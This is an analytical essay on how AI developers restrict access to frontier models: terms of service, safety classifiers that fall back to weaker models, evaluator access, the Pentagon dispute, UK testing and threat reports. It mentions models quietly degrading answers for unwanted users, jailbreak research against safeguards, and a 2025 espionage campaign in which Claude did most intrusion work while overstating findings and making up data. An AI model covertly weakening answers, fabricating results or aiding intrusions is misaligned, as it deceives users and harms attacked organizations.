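Besides putting safeguards on a model, a developer can hinder competitors through its terms of service. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using its services to develop competing products or to train AI models. The LessWrong essay points out that, read literally, these terms could cover almost any AI research. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such restrictions are standard across the industry. They are ordinary commercial terms that apply equally to careful and careless competitors.

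Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* quotes an Anthropic spokesman as saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tool in "direct violation" of the terms. Anthropic cited this breach of contract, rather than any danger, as its reason.

#### Windsurf

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off direct capacity for several Claude 3 models to Windsurf, a popular coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf removed direct access to those models for its free users and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

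Kaplan cited competition and scarcity and made no claim about safety. Later events support his account. After OpenAI's purchase fell through and another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July 2025, Windsurf regained full access to Claude, even though its product was much the same.

#### Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic gave mainly security reasons for its September 2025 ban on companies with majority owners in China and other unsupported countries. It argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they operate abroad. It also said the companies could use Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

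Anthropic's ownership rule is much broader than it would need to be just to exclude competitors. It covers Chinese-owned shipping companies and games studios as well as Chinese AI developers, so Anthropic gave up customers who posed no threat to its business. That makes the security explanation more plausible, although it doesn't show that a ban based on ownership is well designed.

#### Cursor

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier, as Channel Insider reported in *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). OpenAI proposed November 12 as the final date, giving the longest notice its contract provided for, and said it would not supply future models in the meantime.

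OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives trust and contract as the reasons for the decision. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also mentions a "new level of accountability" for how customers use its more capable models. This comes close to a safety reason, but OpenAI doesn't identify a specific danger from Cursor.

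IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says model access has become a "competitive instrument" and notes that OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex. It adds that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. The withdrawal therefore affects Cursor's business more than its users' ability to do anything dangerous.

### How to tell a safety rule from a competitive one

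A company can restrict access for both safety and profit, and it is often impossible to tell from the effects which motive mattered more. If withholding Fable 5 delays a careless rival by three months, it delays a possibly unsafe model and also gives Anthropic three more months without a new competitor. A developer that cared only about safety or only about profit would refuse this rival.

A developer's motive is easier to identify when safety and market protection would lead to different decisions. A developer acting only for safety would serve a competitor with good safeguards and refuse a dangerous customer that wasn't a competitor, while one acting only to protect its market would do the opposite.

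| Restriction | Stated ground | Can a careful rival get access? | Does it also keep out risky non-rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards on Mythos-class models | Safety | Yes, through vetted programs | Yes |
| Fable 5's limits on AI development | Safety and contract, later also national security | No known route | Yes, if they request the restricted tasks |
| Terms against competing models, including the OpenAI cutoff | Contract | No | No |
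| Windsurf cutoff | Competition and scarce capacity | No | No |
| Ban on Chinese-owned companies | Security, with competition mentioned | No, because ownership decides | Yes, if they have the same kind of owner |
| Cursor cutoff | Contract and trust | Unclear | Unclear |

Of Anthropic's restrictions, the cyber safeguards are most clearly not aimed at rivals. Anthropic included Google, a frontier competitor, among the first members of Project Glasswing, while withholding the same cyber abilities from small companies that posed no competitive threat. The biology safeguards also look like a genuine safety measure. Anthropic tells professional biologists that it does not recommend Fable 5 for their research, and its willingness to discourage potential customers suggests that it is worried about the risk.

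Anthropic's limits on AI development are harder to explain as safety measures than its limits on cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic's concern is that other developers lack adequate safeguards, a developer that has them should be able to qualify for an exception. Anthropic has programs for vetted users in cybersecurity and has planned one for biology, but it has announced no equivalent for frontier AI development. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, defines the cyber and biology categories by the harm a request could enable, but defines the AI development category by whether a request could help to build "competing AI models". Anthropic also uses the phrase "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the system card.

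Anthropic's safety concern was probably sincere. It had described the risk of accelerating less careful developers in a February report, four months before it launched Fable 5. The safeguard also restricts use by task, so it can block people who don't intend to compete with Anthropic, although this may only mean that the classifier can't tell who is a competitor. Even so, the restrictions correspond more closely to competition with Anthropic than to danger.

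Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic would be entitled to refuse this help even if its reasons were purely competitive. Companies do normally seem entitled to make such choices, subject to antitrust law. But a developer that presents a commercial rule as a safety rule asks people to accept it on different grounds, and they will find the developer's next safety rule harder to believe, as Ball warned.

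The Cursor case is harder to judge. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including while the two sold competing coding tools, so competition with Codex alone hadn't been enough to end the relationship. OpenAI cut Cursor off because of its new owner, SpaceX, which was both a competitor in frontier AI and, by OpenAI's account, a customer with a record of broken contracts. If OpenAI kept supplying a coding tool after a rival with a clean record bought it, that would support OpenAI's explanation, but if it cut that tool off too, competition would seem the better explanation.

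## Which researchers, defenders and firms are shut out?

Anthropic's limits on AI development affect few organizations, and many of those can train their own models. Safety restrictions in biology and cybersecurity affect far more people, most of whom don't compete with any developer. They include drug researchers and security staff at small companies, as well as the outside experts who test whether the models are safe.

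### Biologists

For the first two months after Anthropic launched Fable 5, biologists who asked it about their work usually got answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also reported that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Employees judged both results, so they may overstate the benefit, but they suggest that biologists lost a lot when Opus 4.8 answered instead.

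Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains that the company blocked so much because useful and dangerous biology often look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone developing a weapon could describe their work in similar terms. Waiting for a classifier that could make finer distinctions would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

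Fallback set biologists back very little compared with that delay, since they would have been using an Opus model anyway. This is a good reply to the complaint that Anthropic shut them out, but it doesn't address competition among biologists. Anthropic's own scientists had the full model from the start, and the company planned to admit a small number of outside researchers. A laboratory that has to wait can lose a patent or a publication to one that doesn't, even if its tools are no worse than before.

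In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, consulted experts on the changes and retrained it. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology course, and it gave clinicians more support. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the change a rewrite rather than a removal, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

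Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. A virologist with a free subscription could still be unable to do virology with Anthropic's best model.

Professionals get access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users a Mythos model with looser biology safeguards. In June Anthropic expected to admit some researchers within weeks. By September 1 it had enrolled its first participants but had not opened enrollment more widely, and only US organizations could use the new Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By late November life scientists could apply to use its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most professionals therefore waited at least three months for a chance to apply.

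OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. The program considers only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and it looks at their biosafety and security controls. This makes sense for dangerous work, but it rules out even careful independent scientists.

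### How many harmless requests do the safeguards block?

Anthropic's figures show that its safeguards have become less intrusive, but they don't measure how often legitimate professionals get blocked. Suppose 1,000 biology requests fall back each day, 900 of them everyday health questions and 100 from professional researchers. If Anthropic stops blocking 850 of the health questions, fallbacks drop by 85% without helping any of the researchers. The real numbers are probably less extreme, but Anthropic has since described the 85% improvement as applying to elementary biology and medical questions.

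The count also depends on what a developer means by a false positive. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and it does intend to block dual-use research. By this definition, a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question that falls back and gets a worse answer is not a false positive. A company could therefore have no false positives by its own count and still exclude an entire profession.

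The same problem affects the figures for cybersecurity. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the public use Fable to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sends several kinds of work to Opus models, including authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for flaws. Fable's classifiers also remain more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

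A better way to measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate work is to give the same model the same tasks with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since the two differ only in their safeguards, the restrictions apparently stopped Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could do. These are false positives, because nobody running a benchmark is planning an attack. The loss looks smaller for the next version. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Working biologists and security teams could lose much more, because their mix of tasks differs from that of either test.

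Public rules have blocked legitimate work too. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a 2013 change that extended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on export controls, to software for breaking into computers. Critics said it hindered ordinary security work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. After a backlash between 2015 and 2017, the US declined to adopt the rule as first written, and its scope was narrowed. Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguard much faster, in two months, but it also decided for itself which objections to accept.

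### Security teams outside Glasswing

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, three large sellers of security products, were among the first members of Project Glasswing. Smaller vendors had to compete with them without the model. Axios observed that access to models now gave firms in this industry an advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure had long done. Anthropic's choice could favour these three over their competitors, though there is no sign that it meant to.

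By late May, members had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

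Mozilla's results give the clearest idea of what outsiders were missing. Using Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the code had changed between versions and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Open models have also reproduced some of Mythos' findings. Even so, a company with a product as complicated as Firefox and no access to Mythos probably left many flaws undiscovered.

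How much exclusion harms an organization depends on whose software it uses. A small clinic didn't need access to Mythos to benefit from Mozilla's work, because it received the fixes when Firefox updated. It got no such benefit for software it had commissioned itself, because no member of Glasswing had a reason to scan it. Brett Goldstein similarly argued in the New York Times that Mythos put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage.

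These teams may have the most to gain from AI that tests defences. Happe and colleagues point out that security testing takes so much skilled labour that organizations tend to buy too little of it. A cheap automated tester would help a small company that can't afford a human one. But Anthropic lets its best models do break-in tests only for organizations with a record in security. A company that has never been able to afford security staff will struggle to show such a record.

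Excluded teams had some help in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes, and within three weeks customers had used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. When Fable 5.1 was released on September 1, the public could use a Mythos-class model to look for flaws. By then, Glasswing's launch members had a lead of almost five months.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

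Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and their main problem with Mythos has been the number of bug reports it produces. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May it had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% of those were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

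Maintainers must design, test and release a fix for each report. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, asked Anthropic to slow down.

According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, less than 1% of the findings had been patched by September. ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck*, which summarizes his analysis, adds that only about 10% had reached the disclosure stage. The 1% figure appears to cover the open-source scan, not the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found, largely in their own products. It is also a share of all findings, including the many that nobody had yet checked or reported to a maintainer.

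The share of *reported* flaws that maintainers have fixed is higher, though still low:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws disclosed | Projects | Known to be patched | Patched, as a share of disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

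In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual deadline before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. And open-source maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, because every flaw disclosed by May 22 had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those flaws, they would cover only about 40% of them.

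Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discoveries but called it weird that almost none had been patched, and suggested that something about the data was fishy. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had earlier searched the public database of software flaws and found only 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers. It noted that Anthropic had not published a full list. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but the public must therefore take much of Glasswing's success on trust.

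Maintainers of open-source software can't keep up with the bugs they already know about, so these results weaken the case for giving Mythos to many more people just to find bugs there, and strengthen the case for giving it to people who can fix the code. Anthropic said customers of Claude Security patched faster largely because they were repairing their own software. It has funded open-source security groups, let maintainers apply for access and, in October, begun offering free scans to projects that opt in. The reports go out without human review, so they could help a well-staffed project but give a small one more than it can handle.

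### Independent evaluators

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and they rely on the companies they assess to give them access. A developer can decide which version of a model an evaluator sees, for how long, and how much the evaluator may learn about the safeguards. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how freely they may test a model. It also expects evaluators to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated.

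Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows both the value and the limits of outside testing. The company said an external partner, which it didn't name, had found the model's cyber safeguards to be the most robust of any it tested. To its credit, Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But readers still relied on Anthropic to decide which outside results to publish.

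Researchers without an invitation face a more basic problem. To find out whether a safeguard works, they have to try to defeat it, which looks like an attack and may break the developer's terms. The company can then close their accounts. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. It had two parts:

- **A legal safe harbor** would commit developers not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly.
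- **A technical safe harbor** would protect those people's accounts from suspension, for example by having an independent body vet researchers or review the bans.

The second part matters more for a developer's power over access, since a researcher with no account can't test a closed model even if nobody intends to sue. It would also have let people outside the company make some decisions about researchers. But an attacker could pose as a researcher, so someone would still have to vet applicants.

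The proposal has not become a common standard. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a related request to exempt researchers who bypass AI safeguards from liability under copyright law. Two years after the proposal, RUSI still found no shared understanding of what adequate access for evaluators means. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law and appoint independent experts, so it depends less on a developer's goodwill. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator.

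### Is exclusion temporary?

Developers say that they will widen access as their safeguards improve, and Anthropic's record since April largely bears this out. Its newer models also overtake the restricted ones quickly. Results published with Mythos 5.2 in November include scores for Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's less capable line, with its safeguards removed:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
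|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyber operations (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 was available by early October, and Anthropic found that it beat September's best restricted model on all three tests, so a lead in raw ability lasted only weeks. Excluded researchers can't take full advantage of this, because the version of Opus 5.5 on general sale has safeguards too. Waiting for a better model won't get them permission, so the biologist who studies viruses and the small company that wants a break-in test still have to persuade a developer to admit them.

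## What leverage do developers have over governments?

Governments want frontier models for military and intelligence work and for defending their own networks, so a developer's refusal to give them access harms them, as it does a firm. But a government can retaliate by cancelling contracts, restricting exports or passing a law, while a small company can do little except apply again.

In 2026, developers refused governments certain uses of their models, chose which countries' organizations to serve first, and withheld new models from a public testing body.

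### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

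In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would leave the law as the only limit on how it used a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

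The label goes further than ending a contract, because it also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, even if they have no objection to Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. It won in California in August. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge there found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI use. Anthropic lost in Washington on September 25, when the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

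According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term the Pentagon thought essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges read the department's motives quite differently.

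On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth didn't give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, although the majority had found that it got both.

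Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small sample to predict from. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

Anthropic never accepted "any lawful use" and the Pentagon never accepted the two prohibitions, but the Pentagon is ahead in the fight that followed. Anthropic lost a large customer and its place in other companies' defence work, while the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but it didn't stop the government from pursuing either with another model.

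The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Mythos all the same. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a month after the department ordered its products removed, so the agency was not just slow to uninstall old software. Perhaps the department could replace Claude as a general assistant but had no substitute for Mythos in finding software flaws. If so, Anthropic had leverage over one part of the department, though not enough to win a concession. The Pentagon kept the label and continued to defend it in court.

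### Refusing a government and overruling one

The case against Anthropic is partly about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can forbid uses that the law allows, it adds limits that no legislature has passed. The D.C. Circuit majority took this view, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

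A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on a theory of democracy. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) takes the ruling's central point to be that the Pentagon doesn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is hard to dispute, since a military that can't be sure its software will work is right to look for other software.

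Defenders of Anthropic can reply that refusing a government does not overrule it, because a government that can't have Claude may still do anything the law permits by other means. The refusal makes the work more expensive and draws public attention to it. This could matter a great deal for mass surveillance, which used to need many people to read and sort what the state collected. Some of those people might object, resign or talk to a journalist. Using a model for the same work removes that obstacle, which a developer can restore a little by refusing.

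"Lawful" may also be a weaker limit than it sounds. Officials and their lawyers decide what the law allows, often in secret, and legislators wrote much of it when nobody could easily analyse a whole population's records. A court may correct a wrong interpretation, but perhaps only years later.

A developer's refusal is an unreliable check on the state. It fails as soon as one capable competitor agrees to do the work. It also depends on the views of a few executives, who might change their minds when offered a larger contract, and who could use the same power to refuse something the public badly needs. A statute against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and every agency, so refusal is most useful where no such statute exists.

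Timing also makes the Pentagon's case stronger than it first appears. A buyer can plan around a company that refuses to sell, but a developer that sells access and keeps control of the model might interfere later, in the middle of an operation. In June, Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 showed that a developer could quietly weaken a model's answers for users it didn't want to help. This came three months after the designation, so it can't have been the department's reason, but it makes the fear of interference easier to understand.

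This worry justifies keeping Claude out of systems that the military depends on, but not punishing a company for stating its terms openly and declining to change them. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to such punishment. If a developer can expect to lose its other defence-related business whenever it refuses the Pentagon, few will refuse, and whatever protection their refusals offered will mostly disappear.

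### Choosing among countries

Developers also decide which foreign organizations get their restricted models. A Chinese think tank reportedly asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The refusal was consistent with Anthropic's existing ban on Chinese customers.

Friendly countries are a harder case. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it added organizations in more than 15 countries, which left most countries without a member. A power company in a country without a member had to wait, and so did the government responsible for that country's electricity supply.

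*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Mythos led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". JPMorganChase had been a member of Glasswing from its first day, but European banks had no access. European officials therefore had to worry about a tool that could be used to attack their banks but that the banks couldn't use to defend themselves.

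There is no public sign that Anthropic asked any foreign government for something in return. Like a supplier of scarce vaccines, it had power over them because it decided who would be protected first, even if it had no wish to bargain. Governments in that position have a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

Those denied access also have a reason to find another supplier. The French developer Mistral responded to the banks' exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos by building its own model. That model can be useful to the banks without matching Mythos, because they can't use Mythos. Anthropic could enforce its choice in the short run, but doing so gave a European competitor a market.

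By the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it was no longer deciding alone who could use its models. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the launch as "in collaboration with the US government", though Anthropic was suing the Defense Department at the time. After the directive that suspended both models later that month, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described the White House as choosing which companies got new models. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organizations could use it, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign partners. A European bank that wanted the model now had to persuade both Anthropic and the US government.

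### Withholding models from British testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023, tests frontier models before release but has no legal power to make developers hand them over. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

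In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones reports that Anthropic had never done this with a model before. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day.

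A senior US official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and the developers were "American companies". The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

Was this the companies' choice, then, or US policy? The record of which models the Institute received helps to answer this.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did the Institute test it? |
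|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Not before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly held back for US tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 1 | Yes |

US policy mostly explains why Britain lost access to the models of September 22, which *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects to the US request. The same request went to two competitors, and access returned once Washington reversed its position. On October 12, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that developers could again share models with Britain without running afoul of the Trump administration. The Institute then tested the newest models from both companies. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section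 on the Institute's tests, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it received OpenAI's model with the cyber safeguards switched off.

Still, the White House made a request, and no reports describe a legal order, so the companies could in principle have refused. Anthropic appears to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment. A developer that had just spent months in court against one part of the US government, and had seen another part suspend its models, may not have felt very free to refuse.

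The explanation is less certain for Mythos 5.1, because the Institute got to test OpenAI's Astra that same week, which seems inconsistent with a policy covering every new frontier model. US agencies may have finished with Astra sooner, which would fit a rule that they go first. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that Anthropic wanted to avoid scrutiny, noting that the Institute had published awkward findings about Mythos 5 in July. But Anthropic never linked its decision to those findings, and it gave the Institute its next Mythos model, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to avoid scrutiny. Its statement that only US organizations could have Mythos 5.1 also suggests that the restriction came from the US government.

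Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before the Institute's access returned, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on October 11. By then, Anthropic's best model had been in use for about 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, and the Institute had not tested it before release.

Britain secured continued pre-release testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models by persuading the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this. When Bloomberg asked him whether it would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

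Two elected governments wanted different things from the same developers, and the developers followed the one that could suspend their models. The principle that a company should not overrule an elected government does not help in this case, because obeying either government meant refusing the other.

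## What power comes from developers' threat reports?

Governments rely on developers for information as well as for models. When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT for espionage or propaganda, the developer has the fullest record of what they did with it, and often the only one. The developer can use that record to publish a threat report, which is an account of misuse on its service. Most threat reports include an attribution, which names the person, group or state the developer believes was responsible. Officials can respond with sanctions or new laws, even if nobody outside the company can check the attribution.

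### How a developer produces a threat report

An investigation usually starts when a classifier flags unusual activity or an investigator follows up a clue. The investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. Anthropic has treated shared payment methods, related internet addresses and closely timed activity as signs of shared control. This search can widen the inquiry a lot. In August 2026, OpenAI described how it had started with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake research institute that flattered Russia.

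Next, the investigators work out what the accounts were for. A pattern across thousands of requests is more informative than a single request, which is often ambiguous.

Attribution is the hardest step because it can involve several separate claims. Investigators may have good evidence that one team runs forty accounts, weaker evidence that the team is in Russia, and almost none that the Russian state pays it. Developers mark their confidence with phrases such as "likely" or "high confidence", but they share no public standard for how much evidence each phrase requires. Some are careful anyway, as OpenAI was when it noticed that an account in one Chinese campaign had posted the same images as accounts in another and called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

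The developer bans the accounts, often as it finds them, and tells the authorities and sometimes the victims. It then decides what to publish. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and threat research, lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's report of September 2026. The appeals process for banned users does not help a person or company that a report wrongly accuses.

### What only the developer can see

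An AI developer can read the instructions attackers give its models, including drafts and internal memos they never meant anyone to see, while a security firm mostly sees what attackers leave behind on its clients' networks.

Anthropic requires this record to be kept for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, including for business customers and requests sent through other companies' cloud services. It wants the data to spot attacks spread over many requests and to find and reduce false positives. It has promised not to train models on the data, to log all employee access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

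Deleting records protects customers' privacy but makes a threat report harder to audit. Anthropic published its best-known report about two months after it detected the activity described there. If it had been following the 30-day deletion rule, an auditor who arrived on publication day would have found only the records the company had chosen to preserve.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, for using Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days establishing its extent, and published its findings on November 13.

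Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the intrusions, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. The figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't mean that most of the intrusions ran without anyone in charge.

Outsiders could check almost none of this. Anthropic named no victims, so journalists couldn't ask them, and it listed no technical traces that other companies could look for on their own networks. It also didn't explain why it thought the Chinese state was involved. In its public summary, Anthropic first reported that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders couldn't check either figure because only Anthropic had the logs.

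Still, there are reasons to believe the main story. Anthropic admitted that Claude had helped spies break into organizations, had often overstated its findings and had sometimes made up data. A company inventing an advertisement would probably have left these details out. Independent tests also suggest that the campaign was feasible. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that by early 2026 the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company. Such tests don't help identify who was behind GTG-1002, though.

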